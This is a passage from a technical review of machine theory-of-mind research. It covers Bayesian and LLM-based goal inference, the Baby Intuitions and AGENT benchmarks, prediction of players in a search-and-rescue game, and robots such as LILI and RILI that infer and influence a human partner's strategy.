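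The weakest proposal method completed a randomly chosen stack. With 50 samples, it gave the true word an average probability of 0.07 on its own and 0.16 after weighting by the planner. A better method, which concentrated on the latest stack, scored 0.13 on its own and 0.18 with the planner. Planning therefore reduced the gap between the two methods from 0.06 to 0.02.

The researchers also asked 100 people to act as observers. On a scale where 1 means identical guesses, the hybrid's overlap with people was between 0.33 and 0.36, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.44 between groups of people. The hybrid matched people best when it used only two particles. People may therefore infer goals similarly, by thinking of a few candidates and dropping those that stop making sense. The experiment tested people as observers, so it does not show that the method can infer what people want.

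### Language models as a source of hypotheses

A language model can suggest goals for situations that nobody has simulated, so no fixed list is needed. However, some systems also use the model to evaluate its own suggestions. In *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes possible beliefs and goals, then estimates every probability that Bayes' rule requires. This method averaged 81% correct on five sets of theory-of-mind questions, compared with 63% when the same model, GPT-4o, answered directly. The researchers report that AutoToM sometimes proposes irrelevant hypotheses and misjudges likelihoods when several hypotheses are similar. It has no separate planner to catch these errors. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) describes a similar system.

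*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) keeps the planner. A model that handles images and text writes short programs to explain a demonstration. The method weights these programs using a planner-based score, and the model then revises the parts that explain the demonstration badly.

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, also use programs, but check them by running them. Their system, ROTE, prompts a language model for programs that could produce the observed behavior. ROTE gives the action a program predicts a probability of 1 − ε and divides the small remainder, ε, among the other actions. The program's likelihood is the product of the probabilities it gives the observed actions, and computing it requires no planning toward a goal.

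In one study, ten people acted out routines such as patrolling a board, and 25 others watched 20 steps and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted about as accurately as the human observers did. It was more accurate than they were on some repetitive routines but less accurate on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. The researchers state that ROTE predicts only actions, not beliefs or goals. An assistant cannot infer from a program that reproduces someone's routine which parts of the routine the person cares about.

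The most recent of these hybrids helps people steer a robot arm with a joystick. In a system by Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, a language model looks at a description of the scene and proposes goals such as opening the oven. A second step compares the joystick's direction with the direction the robot would move for each goal:

P(input | goal) ∝ exp(β × (similarity + 1))

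Similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Each goal's starting weight is its share of the language model's suggestions, so the model's tendency to suggest some goals more often than others acts as a prior here too.

The system has two safeguards against missing goals. First, it keeps asking the language model for suggestions until estimated coverage reaches 95%. Coverage is 1 minus the fraction of suggestions that have come up only once. It estimates the probability that the next suggestion will be one the system has already seen, so it cannot detect a goal that the language model would never suggest. Second, if the person points the joystick away from every proposed motion, the robot stops assisting and returns full control. Even when one goal's probability exceeds 0.8, the robot contributes only a tenth of the blended motion, so the person can always override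 it.

Twelve people tried the system on tabletop tasks it had not been given in advance, and 11 preferred it to the alternatives, which included steering without help. With the system, participants succeeded about as often and as quickly as when they steered unaided, but spent less time using the joystick.

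## Benchmarks drawn from infant psychology

A network that predicts agents well may have learned general facts about them, such as that they pursue objects, or only patterns specific to its training episodes. Tests on agents similar to those in training cannot distinguish the two. Developmental psychologists face a similar problem with babies, who cannot explain their expectations, and AI researchers have borrowed the psychologists' methods.

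### Surprise as a measure

Babies tend to look longer at events they do not expect, and the violation-of-expectation method relies on this. It begins with familiarization trials, in which an agent behaves consistently, and then shows either an expected or a surprising test trial. In a 1998 study by Amanda Woodward, babies of five and nine months repeatedly saw a hand reach for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. After the toys changed places, the babies looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball. They looked longer even though the leftward movement was more familiar, so they had apparently connected the hand with the ball rather than with the location.

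Researchers use a network's prediction error in place of looking time. They show the network both versions of the test trial and count the pairs in which the surprising version produces the larger error. Guessing would score 50%. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains that, for video models, the method assumes a model whose predictions capture the real principles will have lower errors on plausible videos. The score does not depend on the size of the difference, so it does not test calibration.

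### The Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues (2021), in *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)*, adapted several infant studies into animations of simple shapes moving around a gridworld, seen from above. Each episode has eight familiarization trials and a test trial. There are five tasks:

- **Preference.** An agent keeps going to the same one of two objects, in roughly the same place. When the objects swap places, it should follow the object.
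- **Multi-Agent.** If the original agent chooses the other object, this should be more surprising than if a newcomer does.
- **Inaccessible Goal.** Choosing the other object should be less surprising when walls enclose the favorite.
- **Efficient Action.** An agent that has taken efficient routes should find a new one when the obstacles change. An agent that has made needless detours should create no such expectation.
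- **Instrumental Action.** An agent that has used a key to remove a green barrier should fetch the key only when a barrier is in its way.

The benchmark's 28,000 training episodes all have expected outcomes and teach the necessary skills separately. In some, an agent crosses the board to a single object, and in others it consistently chooses the same one of two objects right beside it. A network has to combine these skills to pass the Preference task.

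Gandhi and colleagues tested three networks modeled on the ToMnet. Each network summarizes the familiarization trials in a character embedding. BC-MLP and BC-RNN predict the agent's next move, but BC-MLP processes each step separately, while BC-RNN processes the steps in order. Video-RNN predicts the next video frame. The table shows the percentage of pairs each network ranked correctly.

| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
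|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-Agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible Goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficient: old path, now a detour | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficient: detour of equal duration | 99.1 | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| Efficient: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
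| Instrumental: barrier in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

The networks were good at finding short paths but poor at using an agent's earlier actions. In about 70% of trials on the Preference task, BC-RNN and Video-RNN predicted that the agent would go to the closer object, regardless of which object it had chosen earlier. BC-MLP scored well below chance because it had learned to predict the location instead of the object. On the Instrumental task, the networks mostly predicted that the agent would go straight to its goal, which is right only when no barrier blocks the way.

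### What babies do on the same tests

The original infant studies used varied displays, including live actors and puppets, so it was unclear whether babies would respond to shapes seen from above. Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023), in *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom. They tested 26 babies on two tasks, then another 58 on six, after splitting Efficient Action into separate tasks for efficient and inefficient agents.

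In both experiments, the babies looked longer when an agent abandoned its usual object and when an efficient agent took a detour, though the first result was barely significant in the larger experiment (p = 0.049). On the other four tasks, looking times did not differ significantly, so the babies' behavior does not confirm the benchmark's intended answers. The researchers suggest that changes in the layout may have confused the babies, that a new agent may have attracted attention simply by being new, and that the babies had no experience with the key.

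Stojnić and colleagues then put each network's surprise and the babies' looking times on a common scale and measured how far they differed. The average difference was 0.30 for Video-RNN, 0.32 for BC-RNN and 0.49 for BC-MLP. An imaginary observer that showed no surprise at anything did better, at 0.14. This result reflects the measure as much as the networks, because the babies' own reactions differed little on most tasks, which puts such an observer close to them. In the more informative Preference task, the babies expected the agent to follow the object, while BC-MLP predicted it would go to the old location and the other networks favored neither.

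The researchers also conclude that babies, unlike the networks, expect even a previously inefficient agent to act efficiently in a new environment. The evidence is weak because the babies showed no significant surprise at the inefficient agent's detours. The conclusion relies on finding no significant difference between the babies' reactions to efficient and inefficient agents.

### AGENT and its Bayesian planner

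*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) is a similar benchmark with 9,240 three-dimensional animations of agents that climb ramps, jump over walls and cross gaps. Two of its four scenarios, Goal Preferences and Action Efficiency, largely overlap with the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. In a third, Unobserved Constraints, an agent leaps behind a screen, which then falls to reveal either a wall that justifies the leap or a scene in which the leap was wasteful.

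The fourth scenario, Cost-Reward Trade-offs, comes closest to testing whether an observer can infer a reward function. Suppose an agent loses 2, 5 or 8 points for climbing a low, medium or high wall. It climbs the medium wall for an apple but not the high one, and the low wall for a pear but not the medium one. The apple must then be worth between 5 and 8 points to the agent, and the pear between 2 and 5. In the test trial, both objects are available together for the first time, and the agent should choose the apple. An observer can pass by working out only which object the agent values more, so a high score does not show that it has estimated the two values.

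To check that the trials made sense to people, the researchers asked 300 adults to rate how surprising the test videos were. The average ratings ranked every pair correctly, and the researchers estimated that a single person would rank 91% of pairs correctly.

They then compared two models, giving both the true positions and sizes of everything in the scene. ToMnet-G extends the ToMnet with a graph neural network, which represents the agent, objects and obstacles as connected nodes. It predicts the agent's path, and its surprise is the distance between the predicted and actual paths. The other model, BIPaCK, uses Bayesian inverse planning. It proposes values for the agent's rewards and movement costs, plans a path in a physics simulator, and scores the proposal by

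P(observed path | rewards, costs) = exp(−β × D)

where D is the distance between the planned and observed paths, and β is 0.2. Its surprise is the expected distance between its planned paths and the path in the test video.

| Test | ToMnet-G | BIPaCK |
|---|---|---|
| All types of trial included in training | 86% | 96% |
| One type of trial held out | 63% | 94% |
| One whole scenario held out | 74% | 94% |

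ToMnet-G's results on Goal Preferences suggest that a shortcut helped it reach 86%. Shu and colleagues report that it used the obstacles as a cue instead of working out the agent's effort and preferences. It ranked every pair correctly when the less-liked object was behind the harder obstacle, but when both objects were equally hard to reach, it scored 73% on one type of trial and 53% on another. When the researchers withheld from training the trials in which the surprising agent passes through a wall, the model's prediction error was larger for the impossible path in only 5% of pairs.

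BIPaCK's performance changed little between tests because its designers had supplied a planner, a physics simulator and the assumption that agents pursue objects. The planner in Jha and colleagues' hybrid had also generated the test agents, whereas the AGENT animations came from hand-written movement rules and a different physics engine from BIPaCK's. BIPaCK sometimes learned the wrong values in training for how much effort actions take, so it predicted, for example, that an agent would walk around a low wall that it actually jumped over. It also needs an accurate three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, which may not be available outside a simulation.

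### A hierarchical Bayesian solution

HBToM, the model in *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022), scored between 94.9% and 99.7% on every part of the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. It is hierarchical because it separates an agent's lasting traits from its goal in each trial. The traits are a preference probability for each object and an efficiency, the β of the Boltzmann rule. In each trial, the agent picks a goal according to its preferences and walks there by the Boltzmann rule.

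The prior over preferences is a Dirichlet distribution with α = 1, so the formula for agents that ignore the board applies again, with objects in place of actions. If an agent has chosen object a in n_a of n trials with two objects, then

P(next goal is a) = (n_a + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight trips to the same object, this gives 0.9. During the test trial, the model updates this probability and records the largest change, x. A logistic function converts the change into a plausibility:

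plausibility = 1 / (1 + exp(11.81x − 5.96))

The table shows the result when an agent goes to the other object, assuming that its path eventually makes the goal certain.

| Who goes to the other object | Probability beforehand | Change, x | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| A new agent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| The original agent, with its favorite walled in | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |

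One rule for updating preferences thus handles three of the five tasks. The model also calculates two other plausibilities, one from the change in its estimate of the agent's efficiency and one from how poorly it can explain the agent's movements. It then multiplies the three plausibilities together.

HBToM infers an agent's preferences, efficiency and current goal from the episodes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied almost everything else by hand:

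- the rules of the gridworld, including how keys and locks work;
- a search algorithm that finds the cheapest route to a goal;
- the assumptions that goals are objects and that agents rule out goals they cannot reach;
- the identities and positions of everything on the board, read from data files instead of video;
- three measures of surprise.

The benchmark's training set has no implausible examples, so they also created 220 episodes to tune the logistic functions. They set one of the functions manually.

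The Preference task tests whether an observer understands that goals are objects rather than locations, an assumption built into HBToM. Its success shows that a compact set of principles is enough to solve the benchmark, but not how a system could learn those principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that this approach takes extra engineering, which becomes harder in more realistic environments. However, researchers can read the inferred preferences directly.

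### Shortcuts and broader training

Aru and colleagues' warning about shortcuts applies to more than the ToMnet's false-belief test. Training rewards a network for its score, so the network can learn any rule that scores well, even if people would solve the same task by thinking about minds. In a game where players can cooperate or betray each other, for instance, copying the opponent's last move can succeed without any model of the opponent. Aru and colleagues add that children do not acquire theory of mind by practicing the Sally-Anne task. The task measures an ability that children developed elsewhere, whereas researchers often train networks on the test itself.

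Their examples of shortcuts were hypothetical, but networks tested on the two infant benchmarks did use shortcuts, such as predicting that an agent would move to the closer object. These failures may reflect narrow training rather than a limit of neural networks. Shu and colleagues suggest training on a wider variety of physical scenes first, and Gandhi and colleagues allow networks to learn from other data before taking their test. Aru and colleagues recommend open-ended environments with many kinds of cooperation and competition, but they doubt that more data would be enough, because human brains probably have built-in biases, such as an early attraction to faces, that help children learn about minds.

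On AGENT, broader training raised ToMnet-G's score on the Cost-Reward Trade-offs scenario, but it seems to have helped most where a shortcut was available. The model scored 35% after training only on the scenario's other type of trial, and 80% after training on the three other scenarios instead. The 80% averages 98% on trials where the less-liked object was harder to reach and 62% on trials where the obstacles gave no clue.

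Two newer networks improved on the original scores for the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Hein and Diepold (2023), in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, used a video transformer. Bortoletto, Shi and Bulling (2024), in *Neural Reasoning about Agents’ Goals, Preferences, and Actions*, combined a graph neural network with a transformer in a system called IRENE.

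| Task | Best 2021 network | Video transformer | IRENE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 48.3 | 80.8 | 48.5 |
| Multi-Agent | 50.3 | 49.2 | 74.9 |
| Inaccessible Goal | 81.6 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Efficient: irrational agent | 73.8 | 34.1 | 85.7 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 99.7 | 97.9 | 78.4 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 78.2 | 91.9 | 52.4 |
| Instrumental: barrier in the way | 62.9 | 64.2 | 83.5 |

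Neither network does well on every task. Hein and Diepold found that theirs tended to exploit peculiarities of the training data. Bortoletto and colleagues argue that IRENE relies less on shortcuts, since it does better when a barrier is in the way. But it performs near chance when there is a barrier that doesn't block the path, so it may be responding more to a barrier's presence than to whether it is an obstacle. Its Multi-Agent score is also hard to interpret. A version of IRENE that received information only about neighboring items scored 98.2% on that task but 31.7% on one of the path tests, which suggests that a network can pass the Multi-Agent task without being good at predicting where agents will go.

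Bortoletto and colleagues also trained IRENE on every combination of the four kinds of training episode. Using all four gave the best average score, but no other combination moved the Preference score more than two points from 48.5%. Leaving out the episodes with keys and barriers raised the score for harmless barriers from 52.4% to 92.7%, because a network that never learned what barriers do can safely ignore them.

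All of these training episodes came from the same gridworld, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of much broader training. The best evidence on that comes from tests of intuitive physics, which concern how objects behave rather than what agents want. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) describes video models that acquired some understanding of physics from ordinary footage. According to *Rethinking JEPA* (2025), one such model, V-JEPA, scored 92% on one violation-of-expectation benchmark but 59% on another.

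IRENE's 2024 results appear to be the most recent scores by a neural model on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. Bortoletto and colleagues could not reproduce AGENT's results from its paper, which came without model code, and knew of no other team that had used the benchmark. Newer systems are often tested on other benchmarks. *Who Knows What* (2026), for example, evaluates its method and models such as GPT-5.4 on three theory-of-mind benchmarks, with separate scores for questions about beliefs, goals and social relations. It is unclear whether the large models of 2026 would pass the infant tests.

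## From simulated rescuers to human players

The ToMnet trained on 32 million examples, which simulated agents can easily supply. A team that wants to predict people may have only a few dozen recordings. It can instead simulate people, train a network on the simulations, and test it on the recordings. Jain, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Human Strategies in Simulated Search and Rescue Task*, tried this with people playing the video game Minecraft.

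### Faux humans in a damaged building

Each player controlled a rescuer in an office building after a disaster. The building had 26 areas, such as rooms and corridors, and 20 victims. Five of the victims were critically injured, so they took longer to treat, were worth more points, and could die if the player reached them too late. Players had the original floor plan, but rubble, fires and holes in the walls had changed the routes. Eight people each played three versions of the map, for up to 15 minutes at a time. Six of the 24 recordings were incomplete, which left 18.

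The researchers wanted to predict the player's triage strategy and the next area the player would enter as a game went on. The strategy was either selective (critical victims first) or opportunistic (whoever comes first).

For training, they built simulated players that they called "faux humans". The basic version searched the building quickly and treated as many victims as possible. Real players are less efficient, so the researchers recorded a small pilot group and gave the simulated players three of its habits:

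- **Noisy choice of subgoals.** The agents choose subgoals by the Boltzmann rule.
- **Planning over rooms.** They plan a sequence of rooms instead of individual steps.
- **Greedy exploration.** In the short run they head for convenient unexplored space, while their longer plans follow clusters of connected areas.

These habits became part of the networks' prior, as the traits of any training population do. Jain and colleagues do not report results for a network trained on the basic agents, so how much the habits helped is unclear. They also do not state whether the pilot recordings were separate from the 18 test recordings. If the two overlapped, the test players helped shape the training agents.

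### Networks, rules and human observers

To predict triage strategy, the researchers used a recurrent network, which processes events in order. Each event included the time, the player's position and the condition of the victim in view. To predict the next area, they used a transformer that received only the list of areas visited so far. It had to learn from such lists which areas connect.

Jain and colleagues compared the networks with hand-written rules that start with equal probabilities and adjust them as evidence arrives. The rules raise the probability of the selective strategy if a player ignores a less injured victim, and of the opportunistic strategy if the player treats that victim on sight. To predict the player's next area, the rules use the map's connections and the player's position, and give lower probability to areas already visited. The researchers intended the rules as an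 upper limit on what the networks could achieve. They also recruited 50 online workers to watch clips of the games and make predictions.

| Observer | Triage strategy | Next location |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on faux humans | 70.74% | 66.98% |
| Hand-written rules | 98.80% | 68.53% |
| Human observers | 65.50% | 58.20% |

The next-location result is the better evidence that training on simulated players can carry over to real ones, because the network came within two percentage points of rules that had the building's layout built in. The triage result is weaker evidence because guessing between two strategies would be right about half the time. The researchers tried three recurrent networks and reported the best in their main comparison. The other two scored 63.03% and 67.44%, so some of the lead over human observers comes from the choice of network.

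The rules' near-perfect triage score also needs careful interpretation. Nobody can observe a strategy directly, so its label has to come from the player's actions, and the rules use much the same actions. A player who keeps passing by less injured victims is selective almost by definition. The score may therefore show that the rules summarize behavior well, not that they reveal a hidden intention.

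Jain and colleagues conclude that the computational methods outperformed human observers, but the comparison is imprecise. A game contained about 300 decision points, such as spotting a victim or leaving a room. The observers answered the strategy and location questions at only ten selected points per recording, while the researchers tested the networks at every relevant point. If the selected points were unusually hard or easy, the scores are not comparable. The observers also watched video, whereas the networks received exact logs. Li, Zheng and colleagues describe the same observer experiment in *Human Theory of Mind Inference in Search and Rescue Tasks* and add that the observers chose among three triage strategies, not two, which made their task harder. The sample of players is also small, so one unusual person could account for three of the 18 recordings.

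### Predicting people and judging as people do

A network trained on simulated agents can carry over to people by predicting what they do, as in the rescue experiment, or by judging other agents as human observers do. Baker and colleagues tested the second possibility by comparing their model's ratings of moving dots with participants' ratings.

A network that accurately predicts human observers' judgments may not accurately predict rescuers, and vice versa. Human observers predicted a rescuer's next location 58.20% of the time, so a network that copied all their answers would also score 58.20%. It would match the observers' judgments perfectly but predict rescuers less accurately than the network Jain and colleagues trained.

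Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) studied whether a computer observer judges agents as people do. Their observer is not a theory-of-mind network, because it learns about each agent separately instead of from a training population. It is a cognitive model of memory. It stores cases, each made up of a state, an action and an outcome, and it values an action by averaging the outcomes of the cases it recalls. How easily it recalls case i at time t depends on the case's activation:

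A_i = ln Σ (t − t′)^(−d) + noise

The sum runs over the earlier times, t′, at which the case came up, and d is 0.5. Frequent and recent cases therefore have higher activation. The probability of recalling a case is proportional to exp(A_i / τ), where τ is about 0.35. Without the noise, the model is about seven times as likely to recall a case from one step ago as one from four steps ago. Nguyen and Gonzalez took these settings from earlier research and did not fit them to their participants.

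Their gridworlds closely followed the ToMnet's and also had four objects. The agents learned by reinforcement learning and sometimes settled for a nearby object when their favorite was far away. In the human experiment, 198 people watched 20 episodes and then predicted an agent's first step and final object on six new boards. The model observed 500 episodes. On boards where the favorite was about as close as the nearest alternative, it predicted the first step correctly 55% of the time and the object 60% of the time. Where the favorite was at least four steps farther away than the alternative, accuracy fell to 34% and 35%. Guessing would give 25%.

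People also did worse on the harder boards, and their average accuracy did not differ significantly from the model's at any difficulty level. Nguyen and Gonzalez interpret this as close alignment with human observers. The evidence is weak, because the model's accuracy had a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which could hide a moderate difference. Equal averages can also come from different answers, since a person and a model that are each right on half the boards may be right on opposite halves.

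Nguyen and Gonzalez also ran a false-belief test like the ToMnet's, but without human observers. When an agent could see the objects swap places, the model was more accurate at predicting agents that shared its memory mechanism than at predicting reinforcement learners. In *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025), twelve people answered questions about simulated agents in a gridworld false-belief test, providing a baseline for language models that can process images and video. Because the agents were simulated, this baseline doesn't show how well a model would understand people.

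### Adding human recordings

Jain and colleagues used human data to design their simulated players, and did not report fine-tuning the networks on it afterwards. Jena (2021), in *Learning Mental Models of Experts in a Simulated Search and Rescue Scenario*, explains that the motive for this approach is that human recordings are expensive, and a small set can be used to build a generator that produces many more examples.

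Later work by the same group tested fine-tuning, but not from simulated players to real ones. In *Transfer Learning for Human Navigation and Triage Strategies Prediction*, Guo, Jena and colleagues trained a network on people exploring one building and fine-tuned it on one to ten recordings from another. It learned faster than a network trained from scratch in the second building, but was about as accurate in the end. Fine-tuning did raise accuracy in predicting triage strategy. A network that had learned from rescues with two levels of injury needed only about 30 new trajectories to match one trained from scratch on the full set with three levels. However, rule-based agents generated all the triage data, so this gain is not evidence about human players.

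Zhao (2022), in *Coordinating Heterogeneous Teams for Urban Search and Rescue*, reports that adding simulated players to the training data from human players halved the error of transformer-based predictors. This fits the menu experiment of Hämäläinen and colleagues, in which even faulty simulations helped while good data were scarce.

### When no label exists for a goal or belief

Recordings of people contain no labels for what the players wanted or believed, and correctly predicting an action does not show that an observer has inferred those mental states correctly. A Bayesian prediction of the next action averages over the possible mental states, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is. Testing the prediction checks only the average, not the weights. Suppose a player is about to walk past a less injured victim. The player may be saving critical victims first, or may not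 have noticed this one, and either kind of player walks past 90% of the time. One observer gives the first explanation a probability of 0.99, and another gives it 0.01. Both predict with probability 0.90 that the player will walk past, so they receive the same score. An assistant would need to know which explanation is right, because only a player who missed the victim needs to be told about it.

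Later behavior may distinguish between the explanations. Once the critical victims are safe, a selective player should come back for the others, but one who has forgotten where they were will also fail to return. Li and colleagues point out more generally that an observer can predict a person's actions accurately and still be wrong about the person's mind, because many mental models predict the same action.

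Li and colleagues asked players to think aloud during the game to learn more about their thoughts. The comments were too patchy to serve as a full set of labels, but they suggested why some behavior was so hard to predict. Players often forgot which rooms they had searched, and the share of comments that might involve a false belief rose from 17.0% in the first half of the game to 34.8% in the second. Human observers correctly predicted whether a player would enter a room only 31.2% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. The researchers suggest that observers could not foresee a player's return to a cleared room because nothing in the video had shown that the player had forgotten searching it.

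Other researchers use a later action as the label. *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara, 2021) divides the observer into a belief module, a desire module and an action module. Only the desire module is a neural network, and it outputs an intent, defined as the location the player is heading for. The other two follow hand-written rules. The researchers explain that if all three were networks trained together to predict actions, nothing would force the intermediate outputs to represent beliefs or intents.

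The researchers had no record of the players' intents, so they made training labels in stages. They sampled possible destinations, favoring nearby doors and victims, and used a path planner to find the action needed to reach each one. They then trained a second network to infer the destination from the action. They applied this network to the human recordings and combined its predictions with the place each player reached next.

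The researchers trained the observer on 80% of 75 human recordings and tested it on the rest. It correctly predicted the next room or victim 73.0% of the time. Accuracy rose to 84.0% when the researchers tied the network's internal dimensions to named concepts, such as a critical victim being in view. Some of these concepts recorded what the experimenters had told each player about the game, and without them accuracy was 69.2%. These scores measure where players went, so a player who sets out for a distant room but stops to treat a victim on the way counts as having intended to treat that victim.

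Experimenters can create better labels by controlling what people know. Huang et al. (2023) randomly assigned 57 players to three groups. One group learned how many points each type of victim was worth and what the beeps from a victim detector meant, one learned only about the points, and one learned neither. Three human observers identified a player's group 61.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A neural network from Carnegie Mellon University reached 74.7%, and a Bayesian network, which represents probabilities explicitly, reached 80%. The neural network had a smaller lead over the observers when predicting whether the player would save the victim in view, with 70.44% accuracy compared with their 67.3%.

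Even these labels record what players were taught, which may differ from what they believed. One player who had been taught neither fact saved only critical victims in the first five minutes of every mission. A human observer concluded that this player knew the point values. That counts as an error under the label, although the player could have worked out the values during the game. Players' stated plans were not fully reliable either. Some said they would save a critical victim next, then treated a less injured one because that victim would be hard to find again.

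In *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment*, Freeman, Huang and colleagues (2021) planted false beliefs in 64 teams of three. Team members left numbered markers for each other, but one player's key in each team swapped the meanings of "no victim here" and "regular victim here". Observers had to infer who held which key, predict whether the player with the different key would enter a marked room, infer which map each player had, and forecast the team's score. Human observers beat all six AI systems on all four measures, and the systems were furthest behind on the two that involved false beliefs.

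This reverses the ranking in the single-player experiments, but the comparison is again uneven. The human baseline came from only two or three observers. They watched video and heard the players talk, while the AI systems used mainly game data, so some of the gap may come from this difference in information.

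## Robots and game agents that infer a partner's strategy

The observers in the rescue experiments only had to make predictions. A robot that shares a task with a person also has to act on its predictions, and the person may then behave differently next time. Since 2020, several groups have built agents that summarize a partner's behavior as a latent strategy (a learned vector or category) and adjust their own actions to it.

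### An encoder, a decoder and a policy

Most of these agents have three parts. An encoder, E, turns a record of past interaction, τ, into a latent strategy, z. A decoder, D, uses z to predict something about the interaction. The agent's policy, π, then takes z as an extra input when it chooses an action, a, in state s:

z = E(τ)

prediction = D(z, s)

a ~ π(a | s, z)

Like the ToMnet's character embedding, z is learned without labels. The encoder learns from the decoder's prediction errors, so z comes to hold whatever information improves those predictions. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to earn the agent's own reward.

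### LILI and the air-hockey robot

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, introduced LILI, short for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent. They consider partners who keep one strategy during a round and may change it before the next. For example, a driver behind an autonomous car that brakes for no apparent reason may slow down the first time and overtake the next time. LILI therefore uses the round just played to predict the partner's next strategy:

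zᵢ₊₁ = E(τᵢ)

The decoder uses this vector to predict the states and rewards that the robot will experience in round i + 1. The robot records only its own states, actions and rewards, but it can still learn about its partner because the partner's strategy affects what happens to the robot.

The policy maximizes reward over many rounds, so the robot can gain by giving up some reward now to lead its partner toward a more convenient strategy. In one simulation, the robot had to reach an invisible target on a circle. The target moved about 11 degrees clockwise if the robot finished a round inside the circle, and the same distance counterclockwise if it finished outside. A version of LILI that maximized only the current round's reward went straight to the target each time. The full version learned to stop short or overshoot, which kept the target close to the robot's starting point.

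The researchers then had two robot arms play air hockey. The striker always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker could not see where the striker was aiming. Random movement blocked 18% of shots. Ordinary reinforcement learning, without a latent strategy, learned to defend one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots. LILI blocked 91%. The blocker also earned a bonus for blocks on the left. The striker could aim left, middle or right but never the same way twice in a row, so at most half its shots could go left. Against LILI, 41% of shots went left, while shots against the single-round version were spread evenly.

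The only human opponent was an expert who followed the same rule as the robot striker. The single-round version of LILI blocked 29 of 40 shots, while ordinary reinforcement learning blocked 18. Xie and colleagues had planned to test the full version on people, but it was too brittle because it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which often failed when a person's shots were imprecise. The experiment suggests that modeling a latent strategy helps against a person who follows a familiar rule, but LILI steered only a robot.

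### RILI and partners who adapt in different ways

LILI learns a single rule for how partners react, but different people follow different rules. Suppose a robot pushes four colored blocks across a table and a person stacks them. One person puts the nearest block at the bottom and another puts it at the top, so a robot that has learned to work with the first will get the wrong tower from the second. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) designed *RILI* (Robustly Influencing Latent Intent) for such cases. Its encoder reads the last four rounds instead of one, which gives it evidence about the partner's rule. Its decoder predicts only the robot's rewards.

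A version for new partners, called RILI-Transfer, keeps the learned policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then takes between 10 and 80 action sequences from its earlier experience, predicts the reward each would earn with the new partner, and carries out the best one. The robot therefore doesn't have to relearn how to push blocks.

Parekh and colleagues tested RILI-Transfer with 18 people, who each built 35 towers. The robot earned the most reward for one particular block order, which the participants did not know. The researchers worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told six people to build from the top down, six from the middle out and six from the ends in. The robot had trained on simulated versions of the first two methods but not the third.

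RILI-Transfer earned more reward than SILI, an extension of LILI that tries to keep the partner's strategy stable. RILI-Transfer spaced the blocks out, so people took the closest one first, while SILI often placed all four at similar distances, which led to random towers. The difference over the last five rounds was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test appears to have treated the 90 rounds as separate observations even though they came from only 18 people, so it probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

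In a longer version of the work, Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, separated the partner's current strategy from the rule for changing it:

zᵢ = E_z(τᵢ)

p = E_p(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁, zᵢ₋₂, zᵢ₋₃)

zᵢ₊₁ = φ(p, zᵢ, τᵢ)

The vector p stands for the rule, and the network φ applies it to predict the next strategy. For instance, if a person always copies the robot's last choice of block, z should represent the block and p the habit of copying. The policy also receives an estimate of how uncertain these predictions are.

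Twenty-two people played a total of 15,000 rounds of computer tag against RILI and LILI. In each round, a person chose a hiding place on a circle, and a virtual robot moved toward where it expected to find them. The robot started with no experience and kept learning from one person to the next without any signal that the player had changed. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI. The robot began each round in the upper half of the circle, so people who hid there were easier to reach. In the last 1,000 rounds, people hid there significantly more often against RILI than against LILI, which is evidence that RILI steered them even though they were trying to escape.

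In a second study, 11 people played 30 rounds with each system. The person and the robot each picked one of five blocks, and the robot earned more the closer its choice was to the person's. Both systems had trained on 10,000 rounds with simulated people who copied the robot, avoided its choices or ignored it. RILI matched the person's block more often than LILI for 10 of the 11 participants. LILI picked the middle block 86.7% of the time, although people picked it in only 33.6% of their rounds with LILI. The middle is the safest guess for a robot that cannot predict its partner. The researchers had asked participants to choose a pattern and keep to it, which made them easier to predict than people often are.

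Parekh and Losey also derived a limit on how much worse RILI should do with new partners. If the cost of a round lies between 0 and 1 and the robot has worked with N partners, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

average cost with new partners ≤ average cost with known partners + √((D_KL + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N)

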